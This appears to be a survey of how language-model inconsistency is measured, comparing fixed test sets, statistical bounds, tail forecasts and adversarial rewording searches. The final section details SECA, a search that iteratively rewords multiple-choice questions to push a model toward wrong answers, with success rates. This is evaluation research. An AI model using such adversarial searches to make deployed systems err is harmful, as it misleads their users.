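# Average-case and worst-case inconsistency in language models: fixed test sets compared with adversarial search

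## Three quantities: the average, the worst case and what a search finds

A language model is consistent when its answers to related questions could all be true together. Researchers measure consistency in two main ways. They can count the conflicts in a model's answers to a fixed test set, a list of questions that stays the same whatever the model answers. Or they can run an automated search, which uses the model's earlier answers to choose the next question and tries to find the worst conflict within reach. The two methods can give very different results for the same model. People also cite both kinds of result when arguing about whether a model believes something, but those arguments rest on the unsettled premise that models have beliefs. *Self-Consistency of Large Language Models under Ambiguity* (Bartsch, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2023) noted that much consistency research makes this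 assumption and that critics have questioned it.

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) pairs a forecasting question about whether Cavendish bananas will make up less than 50% of global banana exports "by 2035" with a paraphrase that sets the deadline as "before 2035". If a model answered 30% to one wording and 60% to the other, it would contradict itself. At least one answer would be wrong, and a reader could tell without knowing anything about banana exports or waiting until 2035.

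### Consistency rules

Fluri and colleagues put this kind of reasoning into a general form. Let x₁, …, xₙ be questions and y₁, …, yₙ their correct answers, which nobody needs to know. A consistency rule is a statement that if the questions stand in some relation P, then the correct answers must stand in a corresponding relation Q:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) ⇒ Q(y₁, …, yₙ)

The model's answer to a question x is f(x). The model satisfies the rule if, for every set of questions x₁, …, xₙ in relation P, Q holds among the answers f(x₁), …, f(xₙ). A violation is a set of questions for which P holds but Q fails among the answers. When the answers are numbers, a violation also has a size.

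| Rule | Relation P among the questions | Relation Q among the correct answers | Size of a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | One asks whether an event will happen, the other whether it will not | The two probabilities add up to 1 | Distance of the sum from 1 |
| Rewording | All ask the same thing in different words | All are equal | Largest gap between any two answers |
| Monotonicity | All ask for one quantity at successive dates, and the quantity can move in only one direction | The answers move in that direction | (1 − ρ)/2, where ρ is the rank correlation between the model's answers and the required order |

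The men's 100-metre world record illustrates the monotonicity rule, since the record in 2036 cannot be slower than it was in 2028. The same idea applies outside forecasting. In a test of bail decisions, GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI model, refused bail to a suspect but granted it when the same suspect had an additional crime on file.

A violation proves that at least one answer in the set is wrong. If every answer were correct, then f(xᵢ) = yᵢ throughout, and because P holds among the questions, Q would have to hold among the answers, which it does not. A violation does not show which answers are wrong, or always how many. In the banana case, the right probability might be 30% or 60%, or it might be 85%, in which case both answers are wrong. With yes-or-no questions, opposite answers to two wordings mean that exactly one is wrong, but the pair does not show which.

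Consistency does not show that a model's forecasts are accurate. A model that answered 50% to every question about the future would satisfy the negation rule and the rewording rule perfectly, but its answers would give no information about what will happen.

The proof also needs P to hold. For rewordings, this means that a person or model, called the equivalence judge, has to decide whether the changed wording asks the same question. The decision can depend on small details. A pedant could object to the banana pair, because "by 2035" might include events during 2035 and "before 2035" does not. In *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) used two language models as judges, together with a separate program that tested whether each wording implied the other. Human annotators checked 1,072 question pairs and agreed with the automatic verdict on 96.9% to 98.0%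 of them, depending on the benchmark. That agreement is good, but it leaves 2% or 3% of pairs in doubt, which matters when the violation rate under study is only a few per cent.

### From the average to the maximum

Let s be a set of questions in relation P, and let v(s) be the size of the model's violation on s. If Q holds, v(s) = 0. For yes-or-no answers, v(s) = 1 if Q fails.

The violation rate is the share of question sets, drawn from a stated source D, on which the model breaks the rule:

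r(D) = Pr[v(s) > 0], with s drawn from D

The source might be a published test set, a log of users' questions or a program that generates rewordings. The same model can have different rates on different sources. For numerical answers, counting every violation greater than zero would include trivial differences, so researchers usually set a threshold. In their forecasting experiments, Fluri and colleagues counted a violation as strong if it was above 0.2.

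A rate per answer does not give the number of facts that a model is shaky on. For that, fix a fact q and let a_q be the probability that a randomly chosen rewording gets an answer that contradicts the model's usual answer about q. The share of facts with at least one violation among k independently chosen wordings is then

h(k) = average over q of [1 − (1 − a_q)ᵏ]

At k = 1 this is the ordinary average of a_q, and it rises with k for any fact on which a_q is above zero. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* contains the same construction for correctness. There A_q is the probability that the model answers a randomly worded version of question q correctly. Access@k, the average of 1 − (1 − A_q)ᵏ, is the chance of at least one success in k wordings, and Reliable@k, the average of A_qᵏ, is the chance that all k succeed. Access@k minus Reliable@k gives the share of questions on which k wordings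 produce a mixture of right and wrong answers. Every such mixture contains a contradiction. (The subtraction misses cases where the model gives two different wrong answers, so it undercounts.)

The worst case is a maximum instead of an average:

M(S) = the largest v(s) for any s in S

S is the set of permitted questions, and M(S), the maximum over that set, exists whether or not anyone has found it. A claim about M(S) needs to specify S, because "all grammatical rewordings under 30 words" and "these 20 rewordings" will usually have different maxima.

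Finally there is the result of an actual search. With a search budget B, which limits the number of queries or the amount of computation, the search gets through some sequence of question sets s₁, …, s_T, each chosen in the light of earlier answers. Its result is

m(B) = the largest of v(s₁), …, v(s_T)

Every one of those sets belongs to S, so m(B) cannot exceed M(S), as long as the model gives the same answer each time it gets the same question. A violation found by search is therefore a lower bound on the worst case. A larger budget or a better search can raise this bound but not lower it. m(B) is guaranteed to equal M(S) only when the search tests everything in S. That is easy for a list of 20 rewordings but impractical for an open-ended set. A sentence with ten replaceable words and four choices for each already has 4¹⁰ versions, a little over a million.

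One counterexample shows that a model breaks a rule, but a search that finds none is weak evidence that the model follows it. If one in 10,000 permitted question sets contains a violation, a thousand random draws will miss all of them with probability 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 90%.

If T independent random draws contain no violations, a standard 95% confidence bound puts the violation rate below roughly 3/T, so a thousand draws without a violation suggest a rate under 0.3%. They put no limit on how large a violation in the remaining 0.3% might be. A guided search that finds no violations is even harder to interpret, because its questions are not a random sample and the 3/T bound does not apply. The model may be very consistent, or the search may be ineffective at finding violations.

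### One hundred facts, twenty rewordings each

These quantities can differ widely. Suppose a model is tested on 100 facts, with a yes-or-no question about each fact worded in 20 ways that all mean the same thing. Of its 2,000 answers, 40, or 2%, contradict the answer it usually gives for that fact. If those 40 answers are all about different facts, the model contradicts itself on 40% of the facts.

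With a 2% average, anywhere from 5% to 40% of the 100 facts could have at least one contradiction. The share is 40% if the 40 contradictions fall on 40 separate facts. If they fall independently, a given fact has no contradictions with probability 0.98²⁰, or about 0.67, so about 33% of the facts have at least one. The share is 5% if all 40 fall on the same five facts, for example eight on each, and the model is stable on the other 95. They could not fall on fewer than five, because the usual answer to a yes-or-no question needs a majority, which leaves room for at most nine contrary answers out of 20.

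The two arrangements would also differ for someone asking about a particular fact. With scattered contradictions, the worst of the 100 facts would typically have two or three contradictory answers out of 20. If the contradictions are concentrated in five facts, the model reverses itself on 40% of the rewordings for each of them, and it becomes less clear that it has a "usual answer" for those facts.

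The difference between the two models would grow with more rewordings. At 100 rewordings per fact, the scattered model contradicts itself on 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ of the facts, about 87%, while the concentrated model stays at 5%. So a report that a model contradicted itself on a third of facts is hard to interpret without k, the number of rewordings per fact. Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) found this kind of growth in practice in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, where the number of distinct answers kept rising as they added up to five rewordings to the original question.

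With numerical answers, the maximum can rise sharply while the average barely changes. If each of the 40 contradictions is a gap of 0.05 from the model's usual stated probability, the average gap over 2,000 answers is 0.001. If one of those gaps then widens to 0.9, the worst case rises from 0.05 to 0.9, but the average rises only to about 0.0014, a change that would be lost to rounding in most results tables.

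Inconsistency in real models seems to fall somewhere between scattered and concentrated. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper by the same group, tested OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on school mathematics problems from the GSM8K benchmark, with about eight rewordings of each. On 3.09% of problems, the outcome for the original wording differed from the majority outcome across all wordings. On 15.05%, the wordings produced at least two different outcomes. If each rewording had independently differed from the majority at the 3.09% rate, the second figure would have been around 23%. That estimate is rough, and probably too low because GPT-4.1 did worse on the rewordings than on the originals, but it suggests that the differing outcomes cluster on particular problems.

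Two models can also have the same average accuracy but differ in how their errors are spread. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* compares LLaMA-3 8B and LLaMA-3.1 8B, two small Meta models, on rewordings of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam benchmark. Their average accuracies were within 0.1 percentage points of each other, but LLaMA-3 8B scored 10.0 points higher on Reliable@5 and 9.3 points lower on Access@5. Access@5 minus Reliable@5 gives the share of questions that a model answered correctly in some of the five wordings but not all, and this share was 19.3 points lower for LLaMA-3 8B. This was the most extreme pair, but among 118 pairs of models with averages within 2 points of each other, the two measures ranked the models in opposite orders about half the time.

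Those shares are also lower bounds, for much the same reason that a search result is. When tested on more wordings, a model may give a wrong answer to a question it had always answered correctly, and further correct answers cannot cancel that error.

### Wording effects and random variation

Everything above assumes that a model always gives the same answer to the same question, but often it does not. Language models produce text by drawing from a probability distribution. Even temperature 0, the setting that always takes the most probable next word, may not guarantee identical outputs from a model behind a company's interface, as Bartsch and colleagues pointed out. Two answers to two wordings can therefore differ by chance. Asking one wording several times shows how much disagreement arises without any rewording, which can then be compared with the disagreement between wordings. When Faghih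 and colleagues did this with Qwen-3 8B, a small model from Alibaba, on TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions, repeats of one wording differed in correctness 6.6% of the time and different wordings 17.2% of the time. Wording had the larger effect in 11 of their 12 combinations of model and benchmark. The difference was larger still in *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026), which tested models that score recorded behaviour against an instruction. The standard deviation of the scores averaged 0.09 across repeated calls and 0.52 across rewordings. Rewording added little variation in open-ended writing, where Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, compared responses from 42 models and found an average similarity of 0.821 within one prompt and 0.781 across rewordings, although a similarity score can stay high when a single "not" reverses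 the meaning. Chance differences affect a search more than a fixed test set, because a search keeps the largest of many gaps and so tends to keep lucky draws along with real wording effects. The largest gap a search finds should count as a lower bound on the worst case only if it persists when the model is asked the same questions several more times.

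## What a fixed test set shows about typical and rare contradictions

Researchers measure a violation rate by choosing some facts or questions, writing variants of each one, putting every variant to the model, comparing the answers and averaging the results. Elazar and colleagues did this with an earlier generation of language models in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (2021), using ParaRel, a collection of reworded factual queries. Later studies apply the same basic procedure to other models, rules and kinds of question.

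The measured inconsistency rate depends on decisions at every step, so two studies of the same model could report very different rates. Researchers have to choose the rules, the equivalence judge, the violation threshold and the number of variants. If there are more than two variants per fact, they also need a way to combine several gaps into one score. Each variant should go to the model in a separate conversation, because otherwise the model could copy its previous answer.

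### GPT-4's forecasts under four rules

The forecasting experiments that Fluri and colleagues ran in 2023 show how much these decisions matter. They used 380 questions, or 1,220 counting all the variants, to test OpenAI's GPT-4 and the older GPT-3.5-turbo. Three of their rules were negation, rewording and monotonicity. The fourth was Bayes' rule, which connects the probabilities of two events A and B:

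Pr(A given B) × Pr(B) = Pr(B given A) × Pr(A)

Both sides equal the probability that A and B both happen, so they must match. The models reasoned in writing before each answer, and the researchers took the median of three answers to reduce random variation. As before, a strong violation is one above 0.2.

| Rule | Question sets | Strong violations, GPT-3.5-turbo | Strong violations, GPT-4 | Mean size, GPT-4 |
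|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 175 pairs | 52.6% | 10.9% | 0.10 |
| Rewording | 104 sets of four wordings | 30.8% | 12.5% | 0.13 |
| Monotonicity | 50 sets of five dates | 42.0% | 16.0% | 0.11 |
| Bayes' rule | 51 sets of four questions | 68.6% | 58.8% | 0.25 |

GPT-4 was far more consistent than GPT-3.5-turbo on every rule except Bayes' rule, where it was only a little better. Some other differences in the table are too small to mean much. For example, GPT-4's 16.0% on monotonicity is eight sets out of 50, which is compatible with a true rate from about 8% to 29%. The table therefore does not show that GPT-4 was worse at monotonicity than at negation.

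The high figure for Bayes' rule comes partly from how Fluri and colleagues measured violations. They defined the size of a violation as the square root of the difference between the two products that should be equal under the rule, so a difference of only 0.04 reaches the 0.2 threshold. Suppose a model puts A at 50%, B at 40%, and A given B at 60%. The probability of both events is then 24%, so B given A should be 48%. If the model answers 39% instead, the products differ by 0.045, whose square root is 0.21. An error of nine percentage points in one answer thus counts as a strong violation of Bayes' rule, while a negation pair has to miss by more than 20 points.

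To compute the rewording score, Fluri and colleagues took the largest gap between any two of the four wordings of each question, then averaged these gaps over the 104 questions. This score is therefore not a simple average either. In the notation of the previous section, they averaged M(S) over many small sets S of four wordings. If a model answers 30%, 32%, 35% and 60%, the largest gap is 0.30, which is a strong violation, while the average gap over the six pairs is only about 0.16, which would not count as one.

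A score like this would rise if the researchers wrote more wordings, even if the model stayed the same. If the answers to different wordings follow a bell curve, the expected gap between the highest and the lowest is about 2.1 standard deviations for four wordings and 3.7 for twenty. On that assumption, GPT-4's mean rewording score of 0.13 would have been about 0.24 with twenty wordings per question. So a published average can contain a small worst case, whose size depends on how many variants the researchers wrote.

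To see how much of the inconsistency was due to chance, Fluri and colleagues repeated the rewording experiment but asked the same question four times without rewording it. GPT-3.5-turbo produced strong violations on 6% of questions, compared with about 30% when the questions were reworded, so random variation explained about a fifth of its strong violations. They reported this control only for GPT-3.5-turbo. GPT-4's rate with rewordings was 12.5%, so if repetition alone also gave 6%, chance would account for about half of its violations.

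They also tried to make GPT-4 more consistent by telling it to write out the opposite question first and then answer both together. Strong negation violations fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but strong rewording violations rose from 12.5% to 17.3%, and strong violations of Bayes' rule rose from 58.8% to 68.6%. Each rise represents only five more question sets with strong violations, so both may be noise, but there is no sign that the improvement on negation carried over to the other rules.

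### Ten rules and thousands of question sets

In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) expanded this approach to ten rules and generated most of the material automatically. They started with questions from the prediction sites Metaculus and Manifold, and questions that a language model had written from news articles. OpenAI's GPT-4o turned these into sets of related questions, and a language model then rejected any set that did not fit its rule. A model also rated how relevant the combined questions were to each other, to avoid odd combinations such as the value of SpaceX given a 40% rise in Sri Lankan rice production. Most forecasters were tested on 5,000 question sets, 500 for each rule.

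They measured a violation by the profit a bettor could guarantee against the model's stated probabilities, and counted a set as a violation if that profit was 0.01 or more. Answering 50% to a question and 60% to its negation just reaches this threshold. The results below are for o1-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model from 2024.

| Rule | What the probabilities must satisfy | Violations, prediction-site questions | Violations, news questions |
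|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | P and not-P add up to 1 | 58% | 52% |
| Rewording | Both wordings get the same probability | 56% | 53% |
| Consequence | If P implies Q, P is no more probable than Q | 27% | 18% |
| And | "P and Q" is no more probable than P or Q alone, and at least P + Q − 1 | 24% | 23% |
| Or | "P or Q" is at least as probable as either alone, and at most P + Q | 48% | 48% |
| And with or | P + Q equals "P and Q" plus "P or Q" | 65% | 57% |
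| But | "P or Q" equals P plus "Q but not P" | 60% | 63% |
| Conditional | P times "Q given P" equals "P and Q" | 41% | 66% |
| Chained conditional | The same for three events | 30% | 54% |
| Expected evidence | P equals the weighted average of "P given Q" and "P given not-Q" | 47% | 45% |

Violation rates are lowest for the consequence and "and" rules, which only set limits on the answers, so a wide range of probabilities can satisfy them. The negation rule is stricter because it requires two probabilities to add up to 1, within the small tolerance.

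o1-mini's 58% on negation and GPT-4's 10.9% don't show that the later model was less consistent, because the two studies used different questions and different thresholds. For probabilities around 50%, Paleka and colleagues' threshold corresponds to a gap of 0.1, half the gap that Fluri and colleagues required. It is much stricter for probabilities near 0 or 1, where it counts answers of 1% for an event and 96% for its negation as a violation, although the two add up to 97%.

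Averages like these are informative about a model's typical performance. Paleka and colleagues compared inconsistency with each forecaster's Brier score, the average squared difference between its probabilities and the actual outcomes (lower is better). They measured inconsistency by betting profit, and for the conditional rule its correlation with the Brier score was 0.92 on prediction-site questions and 0.71 on news questions. For negation, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36, so on the news questions the forecasters that broke the negation rule more tended to be slightly more accurate. The study tested few forecasters, and some of the positive correlation probably arises because stronger models are both more accurate and more consistent.

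Paleka and colleagues also built a system that adjusted GPT-4o-mini's answers to fit a chosen rule. The adjusted answers were more consistent on that rule, but they were not reliably more consistent on other rules or more accurate as forecasts. This agrees with what Fluri and colleagues found when they prompted GPT-4 to be consistent on negation. A low violation rate on one rule is weak evidence about rules that the test set leaves out, particularly if someone has tuned the model to pass the test.

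### Surrounding text, neighbouring facts and whole cases

Consistency tests can also keep the question the same and change the text around it. In *Is This Your Final Answer?*, Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026) put a sentence before each question that was on the same topic but didn't help answer it. For example, before asking which EP the singer Rosalía released in 2019, they added that an artist might release an EP in any year of their career. They collected 30 answers to the plain question and 30 with added sentences. Their cross-contextual consistency score, or C3, is 1 minus a normalised distance between the two collections of answers, so a model whose answers do not shift scores 1.

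They tested 16 models on six benchmarks and found that C3 was somewhat better than older methods at picking out correct answers. On SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions, a randomly chosen correct answer had a higher C3 score than a randomly chosen incorrect one about 82% of the time, compared with 79% for agreement between repeated answers and 77% for agreement between rewordings. All three methods did poorly on a set of high-school statistics questions, where C3's figure was 60% and guessing would give 50%. The researchers ran ten more models on those questions, and across all 26, newer models tended to have higher C3 scores.

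A rare failure would barely affect C3, because C3 pools the answers from all the added sentences before comparing them with the originals. If one sentence in 30 reversed the answer every time and the other 29 had no effect, only about 3% of the pooled answers would change. With a score based on the largest gap, like the one Fluri and colleagues used for rewordings, the same behaviour would count as a complete reversal. Both scores are computed on fixed test sets and averaged over questions.

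In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model that knows a fact also knows the facts around it. They assembled 2,000 facts, each with about eight neighbouring facts such as prerequisites and implications, and used them to test four open models with around 30 billion parameters. Their neighbourhood score multiplies the share of correct answers to the main question by the geometric mean of the shares for its neighbours. A geometric mean is sensitive to a single low value, so if the model never gets one neighbour right, the score is zero however well it does on the others.

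In a pilot study, the researchers took 995 questions that one of the models, Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, had answered correctly in all 30 attempts. When they added misleading context, the model's accuracy fell from 100% to 33.8%. Thirty identical answers to one prompt were therefore a poor guide to how the model would answer when the context changed.

The neighbourhood score was a better guide, though far from perfect. In their main tests, Xu and colleagues kept only questions that a model had always answered correctly, then showed it a conversation in which other participants pushed it towards a wrong answer. Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct lost 17.6% of its accuracy on the 35% of questions with the highest neighbourhood scores and 28.8% on the 35% with the lowest. The difference was also about ten percentage points for the other three models.

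These results measure contradiction only indirectly. The neighbourhood score counts correct answers, and a model can be wrong about a neighbouring fact without contradicting what it said about the main one. The misleading conversation is also indirect evidence, since a person who changes their mind after several others disagree may be too easily led but has not broken a consistency rule.

Comparing answers two at a time can miss contradictions among three or more. A model might say that Anna arrived before Ben, Ben before Carla, and Carla before Anna. Any two of these could be true together, but not all three. *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning* (Salla, Amancherla and Saravanan, 2026) tested for this with 390 short case files, each with five to eight related questions. For each question, the model had to decide whether the case file proved a statement, ruled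 it out or left it open. A logic solver, a program that determines whether a list of statements can all be true, then checked the model's answers as a group.

The answers could all be true together in only 56% of cases. When the researchers used the solver to detect conflicts and asked the model to repair them, the figure rose to 94%. A model could get a perfect score by answering "unknown" to everything, since that commits it to nothing, but the share of "unknown" answers stayed between 17% and 19% throughout.

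A 44% failure rate for whole cases can arise even when few answers are bad. If each case had seven answers, and each answer had an independent 8% chance of causing a conflict, about 44% of cases would contain at least one conflict. The same model could therefore have a violation rate of 8% or 44%, depending on whether researchers count answers or cases.

### How many violations a clean sample can miss

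These rates are all high enough to detect with a few hundred questions. A much rarer contradiction might never appear in a test set of that size but still come up every day in a system that answers millions of questions.

The 3/T bound from the previous section, known as the rule of three, limits how common such contradictions can be. If the true violation rate is r, T independent draws contain no violations with probability (1 − r)ᵀ. The bound is the value of r that makes this probability 5%:

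(1 − r)ᵀ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives

T × ln(1 − r) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0

When r is small, ln(1 − r) is very close to −r, and so

r ≈ 3/T

If 1,000 draws contain no violations, the 0.3% bound still allows 3,000 violations in a million queries. The true number could be far lower, even zero, but the sample cannot show this. A tester would need about three million draws without a violation to lower the bound to one in a million. A single violation among the 1,000 draws would raise the bound to about 0.47%.

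The draws also have to be independent, and rewordings of the same fact usually are not. A set of 1,000 questions might cover 50 facts in 20 wordings each. If a model tends to be either stable or unstable on all the wordings of a fact, like the concentrated model in the earlier example of 100 facts, the test is closer to 50 draws than to 1,000. The bound would then be about 6% of facts, twenty times the bound for 1,000 independent draws.

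The same reasoning can run forwards, from a test to later use. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) assigns each query a risk score, the probability of a harmful output, and asks how likely it is that the worst of n future queries will score above some threshold τ. If F(τ) is the share of queries that score τ or less, the answer is

1 − F(τ)ⁿ

For example, if 99.9% of queries are at or below the threshold, the chance that at least one of 1,000 queries exceeds it is about 63%. The paper tests its method on 309 queries with 25 rewordings each, using 30% of them to make the estimate and 70% to check it.

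F(τ) is hard to estimate. If a tester uses the share of sampled queries that score at or below τ, the estimate is 100% for any τ above the largest score in the sample. The formula then gives a risk of zero, no matter how many queries are still to come. To predict anything worse than the worst case in the sample, the tester has to assume something about how scores are distributed above that largest score.

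### Extrapolating from the top of a sample

Extreme value theory, a branch of statistics, provides such an assumption. It shows that, under fairly general conditions, the maximum of a large sample tends to follow one of three types of distribution, whatever the distribution of the individual values. Researchers can therefore fit a curve to the highest values in a sample and extend it. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) used this idea to predict how language models would behave over many more queries than anyone had tested.

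For each query, they estimate the probability p that the model's output will show a particular behaviour. Unlike a single output, p distinguishes a query that produces the behaviour once in a hundred attempts from one that produces it once in a million, even if neither does so in the test. They then convert p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. They assume that the highest scores follow the Gumbel distribution, one of the three types of extreme value distribution. In its upper tail, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls linearly as the score increases.

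The researchers fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test. If its slope is a (a negative number) and its intercept is b, the score that only one query in n exceeds is

Q(n) = −(ln n + b)/a

and converting back gives the probability p = exp(−exp(−Q(n))). In practice, this means that −ln p shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries goes up tenfold. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries the one-in-100 query has a p of 0.1% and the one-in-1,000 query has a p of 1%. (Two points are enough for an illustration, though a real forecast would use ten.) Between them, −ln p falls from 6.91 to 4.61, or by a third, and the forecast assumes that it will keep falling by a third:

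| How rare the query is | −ln p | p |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (from the test) | 6.91 | 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 (from the test) | 4.61 | 1% |
| 1 in 10,000 (forecast) | 3.07 | 4.6% |
| 1 in 100,000 (forecast) | 2.05 | 13% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 (forecast) | 1.36 | 26% |

So even if no query in a test had more than about a 1% chance of producing the behaviour, the results can lead to a forecast that the worst of a million queries will produce it about a quarter of the time.

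Jones and colleagues tested their forecasts on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They generated 100,000 queries for each substance and used between 100 and 1,000 of them to predict the highest p among up to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 queries to predict the highest p among 90,000. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some of the misses must have been very large.

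A simpler method, which fits a curve to the whole sample instead of its top ten values, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the tail method. Most queries in a sample are ordinary, and a curve that fits them well can still be badly wrong about the extremes. But the tail method uses only ten values, so a different random sample could give quite a different forecast.

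Jones and colleagues forecast harmful information and choices such as seeking power, and *Estimating Tail Risks* deals with harmful outputs, so neither paper measures contradictions. The method could carry over to consistency if p stood for the probability that a model contradicts its usual answer when given a particular wording. For a yes-or-no question, a tester with access to the model's probabilities for "yes" and "no" could read p from them directly, even for wordings that almost never produce a contradiction. A tester who can see only the answers would have to estimate p by repeating the question, and thirty identical answers give an estimate of 0, which has no finite score and cannot go on the line. Jones and colleagues ran into this problem when they estimated p from repeated answers, and for some substances they had to increase the number of answers per query from 100 to 500.

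The rule of three and the tail forecast both assume that later questions come from the same source as the test questions. This assumption may be reasonable for ordinary use if the test set is a random sample of what users ask, but it fails when the person asking adapts to the answers. Someone who notices that changing "by 2035" to "before 2035" moves the model's forecast by five points can keep that change, try another on top of it, and build on the result if the forecast moves by ten points. After several rounds they may be asking questions that a random sample would almost never include, and neither a bound of 0.3% nor a forecast for a million random queries limits what they can find. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that adversaries may adjust their queries this way but leave the effect on their forecasts to later work.

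They also point out that deliberately optimising for a behaviour can turn up cases so rare that they would never arise in practice. The search can also miss real cases if it covers the wrong kind of input or gets stuck before reaching the worst case. Paleka and colleagues, who describe their ten checks as static, suggest adding an adversarial agent to write checks that a forecaster is likely to fail.

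## Searching over rewordings of one question

The simplest way to look for a damaging wording is to write several versions of a question, test the model on each and keep the worst result. Stronger methods use the model's answers to choose the next wording, or train a second model to write difficult ones. These methods change only the wording, so they give the model no new reason to change its answer, unlike the misleading conversations that Xu and colleagues used.

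### The worst of eleven wordings

Cao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models*, took the simplest approach. They had GPT-4 write ten rewordings of each query in a small benchmark of everyday chatbot requests, then checked and corrected them by hand. They gave the original and all ten rewordings to seven models, including ChatGPT and three sizes of Llama 2. GPT-4 Turbo compared each response with one of its own and estimated the chance that the tested model's was better.

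On the original wordings, Llama-2-70B-chat had an average chance of 32.23%, the highest of the seven. The average was 9.38% counting only its worst response to each query and 54.86% counting only its best, a range of 45.48 points. The larger Llama models gave better responses on average, but their results varied with the wording at least as much as the smallest one's.

These figures measure the quality of responses, not whether they contradict each other. Two recipes for the same dish can differ greatly in quality and still be compatible. The range also includes any random variation in the responses and in GPT-4 Turbo's scores.

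Cao and colleagues also examined whether different models do badly on the same wordings. The three Llama models shared a worst wording on only 2% of queries, Google's two Gemma models on 13%, and all seven models on close to 0%. If eleven wordings were ranked at random, two models would agree on the worst one 9% of the time and three models 0.8% of the time, so the overlap is only slightly above chance.

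The full rankings point the same way. Cao and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's W, which is 1 when all models rank the wordings identically. Its expected value for random rankings is not 0 but 1/k, where k is the number of models. W can be converted into the average correlation between pairs of rankings:

average correlation = (kW − 1)/(k − 1)

| Models | k | W | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
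| Gemma | 2 | 0.548 | 0.10 |
| Llama 2 | 3 | 0.443 | 0.16 |
| All seven | 7 | 0.238 | 0.11 |

A W of 0.548 is only slightly above the 0.5 that two random rankings would average, although the usual rule of thumb counts it as strong agreement. After the conversion, models from one family agree about as little as models from different families. A tester could therefore learn little about one model's worst wording from another's.

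### How SECA searches

Ten rewordings are a tiny sample of the possible ones, and the tester chooses them before seeing any answers. *SECA* (Liang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) introduces a search that keeps the most damaging rewordings it has found and rewords them again. The name stands for "semantically equivalent and coherent attacks", which are rewordings that keep the question's meaning and still read like normal language.

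In one example, the model was given the question "What is the value of p in 24 = 2p?" with four possible answers, and it correctly chose 12. When the search reworded the question as "If doubling the value of p results in 24, what is p?", the model chose 8. Its explanation reached 24/2 = 12 but then continued through some meaningless steps to 8. Both questions have the same answer, so the model's two choices contradict each other.

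The search treats this as a constrained optimisation problem. Let x₀ be the original question, x a rewording and y\* the wrong option that the model considers most likely. The search tries to

maximise log P(y\* | x)

subject to E(x, x₀) = 1 and x ∈ X

P(y\* | x) is the probability that the tested model begins its answer to x with the wrong option, such as the letter B. E is 1 if the equivalence judge decides that x asks the same question as x₀, and 0 otherwise. X is the set of wordings that another language model, the proposer, can produce. Liang and colleagues rely on the proposer to write readable English, so they do not test coherence separately during the search.

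The proposer was GPT-4.1-nano, a small and cheap OpenAI model. Its instructions varied at random, asking for a "creative" rewording one time and a "refined" one the next, because otherwise it tended to repeat itself. The equivalence judge was the larger GPT-4.1-mini. It accepted a rewording only if

- each question implied the other;
- the rewording added no information;
- it left out nothing essential;
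- it kept the original meaning;
- it had the same correct answer.

The search then works as follows:

1. Start with three copies of the original question as candidates.
2. Have the proposer write three rewordings of each candidate.
3. Compute P(y\* | x) for each rewording and discard any that does not beat the best score so far.
4. Have the judge compare the remaining rewordings with the original question and discard any that fail.
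5. Keep the three highest-scoring candidates, old or new, and return to step 2.

With these settings and a limit of 30 rounds, the search can try up to 270 rewordings per question. The best score never falls, because a candidate stays until a better one replaces it. The search can still miss the worst wording, because it drops any series of rewordings that doesn't soon score well.

Scoring by probability helps the search most when the model almost never makes a mistake. As in Jones and colleagues' forecasts, probabilities show differences that sampled answers would miss, so the search can build on a rewording that makes a very rare error slightly less rare. For GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, the wrong option's log-probability rose by about 8.2 on average, a factor of more than 3,000. For Meta's Llama-3-3B, which gave the wrong option a higher probability to begin with, it rose by about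 2.0, a factor of seven.

Step 4 compares each rewording with the original question rather than with the candidate it came from, because small changes can add up over many rounds. One series of candidates began with "What is the wild progenitor of maize?" and ended with "Which historical plant is acknowledged as the ancestor of modern maize?", which no longer mentions that the plant is wild. The order of steps 3 and 4 makes the judge's job harder, because a rewording that changes the question may well make a wrong option more probable. The wordings that reach the judge therefore probably include a disproportionate number that change the question. Human annotators agreed with only about 68% to 77% of the judge's approvals.

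### Thirty answers to each wording

Liang and colleagues took their questions from MMLU, the multiple-choice exam benchmark. To leave out questions the models already got wrong, they kept only those on which all seven main target models gave the correct option the highest probability. This left 347 questions in 16 subjects.

They counted a search as successful if the model chose a wrong option and gave an explanation that GPT-4.1 classified as false or as misrepresenting the question. The model had 30 attempts at each wording, and one success was enough. For three models, they published the following results on subsets of 218 questions:

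| Model | Original wording, success within 30 answers | Wording found by search, success within 30 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 10.19% | 36.86% |
| Llama-3-3B | 48.20% | 80.29% |
| Llama-3-8B | 63.52% | 81.24% |

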